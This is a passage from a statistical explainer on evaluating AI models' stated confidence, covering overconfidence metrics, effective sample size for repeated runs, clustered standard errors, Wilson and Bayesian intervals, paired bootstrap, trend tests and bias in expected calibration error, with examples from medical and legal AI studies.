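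The 8.0% and 1.6% aren't comparable with the 17.4% and 3.1% from the 50-case check, because the tasks differ and so does the meaning of confidence. If a model gives the same harmful wrong diagnosis five times and marks it "low" each time, it is confident by the RadSaFE-200 measure but adds nothing to the Overconfidence Error. Zhan and colleagues' data include five answers to each case, so both measures could be calculated from them.

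### The same count under another name

The High-Confidence Error Rate is the Overconfidence Error for systems that state their confidence as a number instead of a word. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) introduced it in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* to test three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Each system gave a verdict and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The rate is the percentage of all cases in which a system gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10.

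| System | Wrong verdicts (of 60) | Wrong with confidence 9 or 10 | High-Confidence Error Rate | Confident share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 64% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 100% |

Meta AI's Overconfidence Error rate equals its overall error rate because all its mistakes had a confidence of 9 or 10. In one case, it gave 10 out of 10 to a verdict that treated a point of law as settled, although the Supreme Court had since recalled the ruling behind it. ChatGPT had the lowest rate but also the highest mean confidence, at 9.4, so its low rate is due more to getting 53 cases right than to giving lower confidence scores.

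Perplexity's High-Confidence Error Rate is more than twice ChatGPT's, mostly because Perplexity made twice as many mistakes. The two systems were confident in similar proportions of their mistakes, as the last column shows. Calculating the chance that a confident verdict is wrong would also require the number of right verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10.

John and colleagues describe the rate as a measure of risk rather than of calibration. They warn that their prompt may have raised the systems' confidence, because it asked each one to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict. The rate also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would equal the error rate for every system, and raising the threshold to 10 could only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. Zhan and colleagues don't need a threshold, but what "high" means then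 depends on how the model learned to use it.

### The gap-based overconfidence error

An older metric with the same name as Zhan and colleagues' measures something else. Thulasidasan and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for classifiers that give a numerical confidence, because confident mistakes can be especially harmful in high-risk applications. Its formula resembles the one for ECE:

gap-based overconfidence error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × confₖ × max(confₖ − accₖ, 0)

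The last term is the gap between confidence and accuracy in bin k if confidence is higher, and zero otherwise. Multiplying by the confidence gives more weight to a gap at 90% confidence than to an equal gap at 50%. A later form leaves out this weight. In that form, the overconfident gaps and the corresponding underconfident ones add up to the ECE.

Either form requires a number for each of the words "low", "medium" and "high". The next table uses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 on the 50-case check and shows how many percentage points each bin contributes.

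| Version | Form | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | Weighted | 0 | 3.4 | 13.2 | 16.6 |
| Curriculum | Weighted | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Single-stage | Unweighted | 0 | 6.7 | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| Curriculum | Unweighted | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 8.5 |

The weighted totals, 16.6 and 3.6, are close to the Overconfidence Errors of 17.4% and 3.1% only by coincidence. If "low", "medium" and "high" instead stand for about 17%, 50% and 83%, the midpoints of three equal slices, the totals become 14.1 and 1.5, but the Overconfidence Error stays the same because it doesn't use these numbers. It also ignores "low" and "medium" answers, which make up two-thirds of the weighted total in the curriculum version.

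A model can also lower the gap-based overconfidence error by becoming too cautious. Thulasidasan and colleagues studied mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. As they strengthened the blending, the error kept falling, even when the models had become underconfident and their ECE was getting worse. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), Luo, Tao and colleagues therefore plotted an underconfidence error beside the overconfidence error. When they made the training labels more clear-cut, overconfidence rose and underconfidence fell.

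The two metrics can rank two models differently. In the next example, invented Models E and F each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. "Medium" stands for 50% and "high" for 90%.

| Invented model | "High" answers (right) | "Medium" answers (right) | Overconfidence Error | Gap-based overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50 (45) | 50 (25) | 5% | 0 | 0.74 |
| F | 10 (6) | 90 (64) | 4% | 2.7% | 0.48 |

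Model E is perfectly calibrated. It makes five confident mistakes, as many as a confidence of 90% implies for 50 answers, so its gap-based error is zero. Model F makes four and has the lower Overconfidence Error, but its "high" answers are right less often (60%) than its "medium" answers (71%). A doctor who trusted "high" more than "medium" would do worse with Model F than one who ignored the labels.

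## Why five answers to each of 50 cases are not 250 independent answers

The curriculum version's Overconfidence Error of 3.1% is a percentage of 250 answers about only 50 patients. A model that misdiagnoses a patient once will probably do so again when asked the same question, so a repeated answer adds less information than one about a new patient. Treating all 250 answers as independent makes the figures in the 50-case check look more precise than they are.

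### What chance decides

Chance affects which cases end up in the test, and which answer and confidence word the model samples for each case. Repeating the test on the same 50 cases would change the answers and confidence words. If another team ran it with different patients, the cases would change too. Zhan and colleagues don't say how they chose their 50 cases.

The model samples its confidence word as well as its diagnosis. In five runs on one case, it might write "sarcoidosis" twice with "high" and twice with "medium", and "tuberculosis" once with "low". The number of answers at each confidence level therefore depends on chance, whereas researchers can fix the group sizes in a drug trial in advance.

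The curriculum version marked 43 of its 250 answers "high". If every case had the same 17% chance of a "high" on every run, the count would typically differ from its average by about six, whether the runs used the same cases or new ones. If the model instead always marked certain cases "high" and never the others, repeating the runs on the same cases would give the same count each time, but the count for a new set of 50 cases would typically differ from the average by about 13.

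### Error from cases and error from runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the error that comes from choosing cases from the error that comes from sampling answers. Let x be the average score that the model would get on a case over endless runs, and σ² the variance of single scores around that average. With n cases and K runs of each,

variance of the measured accuracy = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

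where E[σ²] is the average of σ² over the cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls Var(x) the data variance and E[σ²] the prediction variance. Extra runs shrink only the prediction variance, while extra cases shrink the whole sum.

In Miller's worked example, difficulty is uniform: the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the cases. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Five runs on 50 cases give a variance of

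(1/12 + 1/30) / 50 = 0.00233

A single answer has a variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 0.25. Dividing this by 0.00233, the variance of the mean of the 250 answers, gives an effective sample size of about 107, so the 250 answers are as precise as about 107 independent ones.

| Cases | Runs per case | Answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 107 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 125 |
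| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 147 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 |

Running each of the 50 cases five times instead of once doubles the effective sample size, but even 100 runs of each case would give a smaller effective sample than a single run on 250 cases.

### The design effect

Real cases needn't follow the uniform example. The general calculation uses ρ, the correlation between the scores of two runs on the same case. It is 0 if one score gives no clue to the other, and 1 if repeats always get the same score. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, and in Miller's terms it is the share of the variance that lies between cases:

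ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²])

For the uniform example, this gives 1/3.

Suppose that each score has variance v and that a tester adds up the m scores for one case. The variance of the total contains v once for each score, plus a covariance of ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different runs:

Var(total) = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent scores would give only mv. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size:

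effective sample size = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between answers to the same case (ρ) is 0.6, five runs per case have a design effect of 3.4, so the 250 answers are equivalent to about 74 independent ones. As the number of runs per case grows, the effective sample size approaches n / ρ, where n is the number of cases. For these 50 cases, that limit is about 83 independent answers.

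| ρ | Design effect of five runs | 250 answers are worth | Limit with endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 250 | none |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 107 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 74 | 83 |
| 0.744 | 3.98 | 63 | 67 |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 52 | 53 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

Zhan and colleagues don't report ρ, but measurements from other tasks suggest it could easily be 0.6 or more. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. An automatic judge tested the code, so there was little grading error. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At those correlations, the 250 answers in the 50-case check would give as much information as 52 to 74 independent answers.

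These models ran at a temperature of 0.3. Many testers use higher temperatures, which make answers to the same case vary more, so ρ, the correlation between those answers, may be lower in the 50-case check. Giving partial credit could also change ρ.

Repeated ratings from a model acting as a judge are also correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and the correlation between ratings of the same item was 0.50 to 0.93. The ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

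Each figure in the three-bin table has its own ρ. For overall accuracy, ρ depends on how much the runs on each case agree on right and wrong. For the share of "high" answers, it depends on how much they agree on the confidence word, and for the Overconfidence Error, on how much they agree on being both wrong and "high". A model that always repeats its diagnosis but picks the confidence word at random has a ρ of 1 for accuracy and 0 for the share of "high" answers.

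### Clustered standard errors

A tester with the individual scores doesn't have to guess ρ. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured figure and the true one, can allow for the repeats directly. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which simplifies to

SE = (1 / N) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ]

where N is the number of answers, s_ic is the score of run i on case c, and s̄ is the mean of all the scores. Within each case, the tester adds up how far the scores lie above or below the mean, and squares the total. Five scores on the same side of the mean build up a large total before the squaring. Scores on both sides partly cancel.

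When every case has the same number of runs, the tester can get almost the same result for overall accuracy more easily by averaging the five scores for each case and treating the 50 averages as 50 observations.

The correction can be large. Miller measured it on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, so each passage corresponds to a case. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when every question counted as independent, a ratio of 3.05. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, treating the questions as independent overstated the amount of independent evidence about ninefold. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths questions translated into many languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

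Medical studies sometimes pool repeated answers. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) asked 22 ChatGPT models ten times whether each of 45 patient descriptions called for emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right in 331 of 450 answers, and the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 69–78%, which is the interval for 450 independent answers. Agreement between o1-mini's runs was 0.69 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa here measures agreement on the advice rather than on whether it was right, but if ρ were also 0.69, the interval should be about 2.7 times as wide.

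Another model, GPT-4.5-preview, was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten on each case, so its 450 answers gave the same information about its accuracy as one answer to each of the 45 cases.

Pooling can also make intervals too wide, depending on what is being estimated. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99 problems. A developer who cares only about a fixed set of cases can ignore the sampling error from choosing those cases, but a hospital has to account for it because its next patients won't be in the set.

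### How many cases are behind each bin

Zhan and colleagues give the number of answers in each bin but not the number of cases. With five answers per case, the curriculum version's 43 "high" answers could come from as few as nine cases or as many as 43. The single-stage version's 67 "high" answers could come from as few as 14 cases or from all 50.

The difference matters for the 82.2% accuracy in the curriculum version's "high" bin. Suppose that 35 of the bin's 43 answers are right, rounding to a whole number.

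| Possible source of the 43 "high" answers | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each case | 43 | 5.9 points |
| Seven cases right five times each, one wrong five times, one wrong three times | 9 | 12.4 points |

Bin accuracy is 81.4% in both rows, but the standard error is twice as large in the nine-case row, where all eight confident mistakes come from two patients. The mistakes in the real data could be that concentrated, because the credit lost in the bin equals only 7.7 wrong answers. If so, replacing those two patients with others could have brought the published Overconfidence Error close to zero or raised it well above 3.1%.

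Even 12.4 points may be too small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that, with little data, intervals based on clustered standard errors failed to include it too often. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian one that modelled the differences between clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

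Publishing the number of distinct cases in each bin would largely show how much independent evidence the bin contains. These numbers would add up to more than 50 because a case whose confidence rating changes between runs belongs to more than one bin.

### How much medical answers change between runs

Recent medical studies find high but imperfect agreement between runs. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* reports intraclass correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 for five models over two rounds of testing. At those correlations, five runs on 50 cases would give only as much information as 52 to 59 independent answers. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, the two models took a medical laboratory exam three times, and kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 across the exam's four papers.

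The type of question matters too. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* found that 93–95% of answers to single-choice questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, stayed the same between sessions, compared with 72–84% for multiple-choice questions. These percentages aren't values of ρ, because two unrelated sets of answers that are each 90% right would agree on right or wrong 82% of the time by chance, with a ρ of zero.

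Some models are much less stable than others. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, o4-mini-high's advice was right in some runs and wrong in others for 20 of the 45 cases.

A total score can stay steady despite many such changes. *Performance of large language models* describes five attempts by the now long-outdated GPT-3.5 at a 335-question exam on radiation and cancer biology. Its score stayed between 201 and 208, even though between 21% and 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The spread of the five totals reflects only the prediction variance, so a result of "61% ± 1%" across runs is almost no guide to how the model would do on different questions.

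Stated confidence also changes between runs. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues asked four models for a diagnosis and a confidence percentage 20 times on each of 94 cases. For Gemini-3-Pro, the confidence from the first run had an AUROC of 0.532, barely better than chance. Averaging the confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer raised the AUROC to 0.661. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.636.

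If a model gave the same answer and the same percentage every time, the two AUROCs would be identical. But the comparison doesn't isolate changes in confidence, because one AUROC scores the first answer and the other scores the most common one. The differences are also uncertain with 94 cases. Still, a tester who runs each case once should expect the result to depend partly on chance.

### What repeated runs are good for

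Repeated runs measure how stable a model is on the same patient, which single runs on different patients cannot do. For the 50-case check, a useful table would show how many cases kept the same diagnosis in all five runs, how many kept the same confidence word, and how many kept both. A confidence rating that changes from "high" to "low" on a second run is hard for a doctor to act on, even if the ratings match accuracy on average.

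The same runs can be used to estimate ρ. Zhou and colleagues got within about 0.1 of it, on average, with two or three runs of each problem. For AI agents, which work through tasks in several steps, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, needed 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Five runs of each case should therefore allow at least a rough estimate, which Zhan and colleagues could calculate from their existing data.

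A tester can also use agreement between repeated runs as the measure of confidence. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, ran a diagnostic agent five times on each of 551 hospital cases and measured how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. This similarity distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.860. The team analysed 551 cases rather than 2,755 answers, stating that repeats were not independent observations.

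Among the 272 cases with a similarity of at least 0.90, three diagnoses were wrong. Extra runs made the same cutoff stricter. It kept 51.7% of cases at 97.5% accuracy with three runs, and 46.3% at 99.6% with ten. But five runs use about five times as many tokens as one.

On a separate set of published case reports, some stable answers were wrong. The agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Answers can also be more stable on harder material. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found less variation on real cases of rare disease than on licensing-exam questions.

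A model's stated confidence can reflect how consistently it gives the same answer. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models labelled tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Their stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.074 to 0.096 when measured against whether another run gave the same label. A model's confidence may thus predict fairly well whether it will repeat an answer, even if that answer is wrong. All seven models also stated lower confidence when they received six tweets at once instead of one.

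### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Lowering the temperature makes a model pick its most probable words more often, so repeated answers vary less. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower setting, even though it seems to remove the problem.

Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong a question it used to get right 40% of the time. The prediction variance (between repeated answers to the same question) falls from 1/6 to zero, but the data variance (between questions) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, and averaging repeats no longer reduces it. Five runs on 50 cases are now equivalent to 50 independent answers instead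 of 107.

Setting the temperature to zero may also change the accuracy. If the chances of a right answer are spread evenly across cases from 1/3 to 1, the model averages 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. A temperature of zero also hides unstable confidence words, because a case that would get "high" in three runs and "medium" in two may get "high" every time.

Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures, asking for exactly three possible diagnoses each time. If the answers had been identical, there would have been three different diagnoses per case, but GPT-4o averaged 4.5 at temperature 0 and 26.25 at temperature 1. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model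 research in psychology* (2025) attributes such variation partly to small numerical differences in the computation, and warns that providers may also update a model without notice.

In the same experiment, the leading diagnosis was right every time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 1, accuracy fell to 70.4% for an infection of the bile ducts but stayed at 100% for carbon monoxide poisoning. Jarrett and colleagues grouped the repeats by case, but the 1,000 answers at each temperature still came from only four cases, too few to show how much temperature matters for emergency cases in general.

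Zhan and colleagues sampled answers for training at a temperature of 0.7, but they don't state the temperature for the 50-case check. Repeating the check at another temperature could change the accuracy, the bin shares and ρ, even with the same model and 50 patients.

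## How precise the figures are, and how many cases are needed

The curriculum version's "high" answers were 82.2% accurate in the 50-case check, but a check on 50 other patients would have produced a different figure. A 95% interval is a range of true accuracies that fit the result. If testers repeated a check many times with new cases and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true accuracy.

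### Why the textbook interval fails in small bins

For a bin with n independent answers and a measured accuracy of a, the textbook interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. It fails for small bins. For nine right answers out of ten, it gives a range of 71% to 109%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. For ten out of ten, it gives 100% to 100%, although ten answers can't prove that a model never makes a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions.

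The textbook 95% intervals are also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests of each accuracy with 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers. Even with 100 answers, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Two other intervals performed well at every size. The first is the Wilson interval, published in 1927. The textbook formula computes the chance error from the measured accuracy, which is itself uncertain. Wilson's method instead tries every possible true accuracy θ and keeps those for which the measured accuracy would be no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

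|a − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

[ a + z²/(2n) ± z × √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The second is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After r right answers out of n, the plausible accuracies follow a beta distribution:

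θ ~ Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r)

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution. For nine right answers out of ten, the Wilson interval is 60–98% and the Bayesian one is 59–98%. For ten out of ten, both have a lower limit of about 72%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which always has at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

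### When a bin shows no errors

A "high" bin without a single mistake still leaves room for a sizeable error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that fits the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* instead recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula and the limit becomes about 4.6/n.

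One of the tests in *Jev-ToM* kept 33 confident answers with no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%. To show that it was below 1%, the test would have needed 300 confident answers with no errors.

Here n is the number of independent answers. Suppose a bin has 45 error-free answers from nine patients with five runs each. The rule seems to limit the error rate to 7%, but if the runs on each patient always agree, only nine answers are independent and the limit is about 28%. (With so few answers, 3/n is too rough, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

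### Intervals for the 50-case check

The table gives two sets of Wilson intervals for the six bin accuracies that Zhan and colleagues report. The first set treats all the answers in a bin as independent. The second assumes the answers come from the fewest possible cases and the five runs on each case always agree, so it divides the number of answers by five.

| Version | Word | Accuracy | Interval if answers are independent | Interval with the fewest possible cases |
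|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | Low | 28.5% | 20–39% | 12–53% |
| Single-stage | Medium | 33.4% | 25–43% | 17–55% |
| Single-stage | High | 35.2% | 25–47% | 16–61% |
| Curriculum | Low | 14.3% | 9–22% | 5–34% |
| Curriculum | Medium | 43.8% | 34–54% | 25–65% |
| Curriculum | High | 82.2% | 68–91% | 49–96% |

The right interval for each bin probably lies between these two. Under the wider one, the curriculum version's "high" confidence answers could be right anywhere from about half the time to almost always.

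The Overconfidence Error needs the same treatment. Its effective sample size is unknown, but a reasonable guess is 74, the value for 250 answers if the correlation between runs is 0.6.

| Version | Overconfidence Error | 250 independent answers | Worth 74 answers | Worth 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 17.4% | 13.2–22.5% | 10.4–27.5% | 9.3–30.1% |
| Curriculum | 3.1% | 1.5–6.0% | 0.9–9.9% | 0.7–12.1% |

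All these intervals are approximate because the formulas assume each answer is either right or wrong, while the judge gave partial credit. Graded scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average, so the intervals may be slightly too wide. They also don't account for the judge's errors, which could shift every figure.

With the fewest possible cases, the intervals for the two "high" bins overlap (49–96% and 16–61%), but the accuracies may still differ. For them to be equal, chance would have to have pushed one figure well up and the other well down, which is less likely than either happening alone. Newcombe's 1998 method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as better than the textbook formula, combines two Wilson intervals into one for the difference. For the difference of 47 points here, it gives an interval of about 5 to 71 points. So even in this worst case, "high" was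 probably more accurate in the curriculum version, but how much more is very uncertain.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

That calculation treats the two versions as if they had answered different cases. A tester with the individual answers can improve on it by resampling the cases (the bootstrap).

The tester draws 50 cases at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn case, the tester includes all ten answers, five from each version, with their confidence words and scores. The tester then recomputes every bin accuracy, bin share, Overconfidence Error and AUROC, along with the differences between the versions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

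Drawing whole cases preserves the correlation between runs. Recomputing everything matters because the number of "high" answers changes from draw to draw as well as their accuracy. Keeping the two versions together removes much of the effect of case difficulty, since a hard case tends to lower both scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller puts the saving at a third in a worked example with these values, but the formula gives a half.)

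Zhan and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for their main accuracy comparison on 897 cases. The curriculum version scored 2.37 points higher than the single-stage version, with an interval of 0.96 to 3.74 points. Without the pairing, the interval could have been as wide as −1.8 to 6.5 points, which includes zero, so chance could have explained the difference.

Other teams also resample the runs. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) compares systems that answer every question once per run. Its bootstrap draws one set of questions for both systems, then draws each system's runs separately. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) draws groups of cases, then cases within each group, and keeps the answers from two prompting methods paired.

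When each case has five separately sampled answers, it is enough to resample whole cases. The differences between case averages already include variation between runs, so resampling runs within each case as well counts part of that variation twice. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases, this double counting makes the interval for accuracy about a tenth too wide.

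Proper intervals can change a ranking. Zhou and colleagues applied a paired bootstrap to their leaderboard of 16 models and couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models at the 95% level. The top three models were among those they couldn't separate.

The bootstrap also has a weakness in small samples, because it can only reuse the cases it has. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow when there were few questions, both for single language models and for paired comparisons. If all the confident mistakes of the curriculum version came from two of the 50 patients, about 13% of the resamples would contain neither patient and so show an Overconfidence Error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that include the pairing or the clusters, and give code for both. Those Bayesian models cover accuracy, so a tester would have to extend them to handle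 three bins whose sizes also vary.

### A test for trend

Three equally accurate bins of similar size come out in rising order about one time in six, so the order alone is weak evidence. A trend test also takes into account how steeply accuracy rises. The Cochran–Armitage test, a standard choice for right-or-wrong data in ordered groups, gives "low", "medium" and "high" the scores 0, 1 and 2 and computes

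z = Σₖ tₖ(rₖ − nₖA) / √( A(1 − A) × [ Σₖ nₖtₖ² − (Σₖ nₖtₖ)² / N ] )

where tₖ is the score for bin k, nₖ its number of answers, rₖ its number of right answers, A the overall accuracy and N the total number of answers. The top line measures how far the right answers lean towards the higher words, compared with what equal accuracy in all bins would produce. The bottom line is the typical size of that lean if only chance is at work. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as evidence of a rising trend.

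| Version | z if answers are independent | z if the five runs on each case always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Curriculum | 8.0 | 3.6 |

The last column divides z by √5, the largest correction that five runs per case can require. Even after this correction, chance alone would produce a trend as strong as the curriculum version's less than once in a thousand checks. The trend is much clearer than the accuracy of "high" because it uses all 50 cases, while the "high" bin may contain as few as nine. The single-stage version showed no convincing trend, but the check could easily have missed a weak one.

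A tester who has the individual answers can use a shuffle instead of the formula. The tester keeps each case's diagnoses, gives the case the five confidence words of another case chosen at random, and recomputes z. If thousands of shuffles rarely produce a z as large as the real one, the words carry information about which cases the model gets right. Moving all five words together accounts for the correlation between runs.

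Accuracy can also drop from one bin to the next by chance. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, argue that accuracy should rise with confidence in models trained to maximise the probability of the right answer, and they treat drops in small samples as noise. This assumption is less safe for confidence words, because the phrases Liu and colleagues tested often changed order from one dataset to another.

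### The 50 cases against the full test set

All these intervals assume that the 50 cases are a random sample of the cases that matter, but Zhan and colleagues don't say how they selected the 50. They say the check followed their "rebuttal protocol", which indicates that they ran it in reply to the paper's reviewers. They give intervals for the main accuracy comparison but not for the results of this check.

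The full test set of 897 cases, where each model gave one answer per case at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), offers a partial comparison.

| Version | Accuracy on 50 cases, five sampled answers each | Accuracy on 897 cases, one greedy answer each |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 32.3% | 26.6% |
| Curriculum | 37.3% | 29.0% |
| Difference | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |

Luck could explain the higher scores on the 50 cases if the 250 answers contain much less information than 250 independent answers would. With 250 independent answers, chance would typically move the curriculum version's accuracy about three points from the full-set figure, and a gap of more than eight points would be suspicious. If the answers are equivalent to only 50 to 74 independent ones, the typical chance error is five or six points, and a gap of eight is unremarkable. The single-stage version also scored higher on the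 50 cases, but this is little further evidence against luck because it answered the same cases.

The five-point difference between the versions is also uncertain. On 897 cases, the interval for the difference was about ±1.4 points. On 50 cases with one answer each, it would be about ±5.9 points, though averaging five sampled answers might narrow it somewhat. The check could therefore have produced a five-point difference even if the true difference were 2.4 points or zero.

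Zhan and colleagues could repeat the three-bin table on the full set without running either model again. Their score for reasoning quality includes a grade for the qualifier, so the 897 answers from each version should already contain confidence words.

### Why ECE comes out too high in small samples

For the expected calibration error (ECE), wider intervals aren't enough, because in small samples the figure itself is too high on average.

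This happens because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap. Suppose "high" stands for 80% and the model's "high" answers are right 80% of the time. One sample might give 75% and another 85%. The two accuracies average to 80%, but each sample's ECE includes a gap of five points. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) explains that the noise in a bin's accuracy averages to zero, but taking the absolute value removes its sign, so it no longer cancels out. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers in the bin.

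Even in a perfectly calibrated bin, chance produces an average measured gap of about 0.8 standard errors. Suppose a model divides its answers among the three bins as the curriculum version does, and its "low", "medium" and "high" stand for exactly its true accuracies of 14.3%, 43.8% and 82.2%. Its true ECE is zero, but its measured ECE would average about 0.035 with 250 independent answers, and about 0.08 if the 250 answers carried only as much information as 50 independent ones.

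The bias is easier to calculate for a squared version of the measure, which Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse. In a bin with true accuracy a and nₖ independent answers, chance adds a(1 − a)/nₖ to the average squared gap. Weighting the bin by its share nₖ/N turns this into a(1 − a)/N, so each extra bin adds a similar amount of bias however few answers it holds. A correction from weather forecasting, which they credit to Bröcker and to Ferro and Fricker, subtracts an estimate of the bias:

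corrected squared error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × [ (confₖ − accₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ) / (nₖ − 1) ]

Here confₖ is the number assigned to the word and accₖ is the measured accuracy of its bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that the corrected version needs far fewer samples than the uncorrected one when there are many bins. For the ordinary ECE, they offer only an approximate correction, without a proof. If the model answers the same cases repeatedly, nₖ overstates the independent evidence, so the subtracted term is too small.

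Kumar and colleagues also describe a bias in the opposite direction. When a model gives many different probabilities, grouping them into a few bins lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. One image classifier had a calibration error of about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that. This problem doesn't arise when each of the three words stands for one fixed number, because every answer in a bin then has the same stated confidence.

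Papers disagree on how much the upward bias matters when comparing models. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees* says the noise is very unlikely to favour one method over another, so rankings remain reliable. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, however, the bias was largest for the best-calibrated models, which understates their advantage. When they used the standard ECE to choose between three ways of recalibrating ten image classifiers, it picked the same method as their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten. A version that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next agreed for seven. Caution about rankings also seems justified for confidence words, because two models that use "high" at different rates have different amounts of noise in each bin.

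*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by using separate data for two steps. In the simplest version, a tester would use half the cases to decide whether each confidence word overstates or understates accuracy, then measure the gap in that direction on the other half. A wrong decision in the first step can only lower the estimate.

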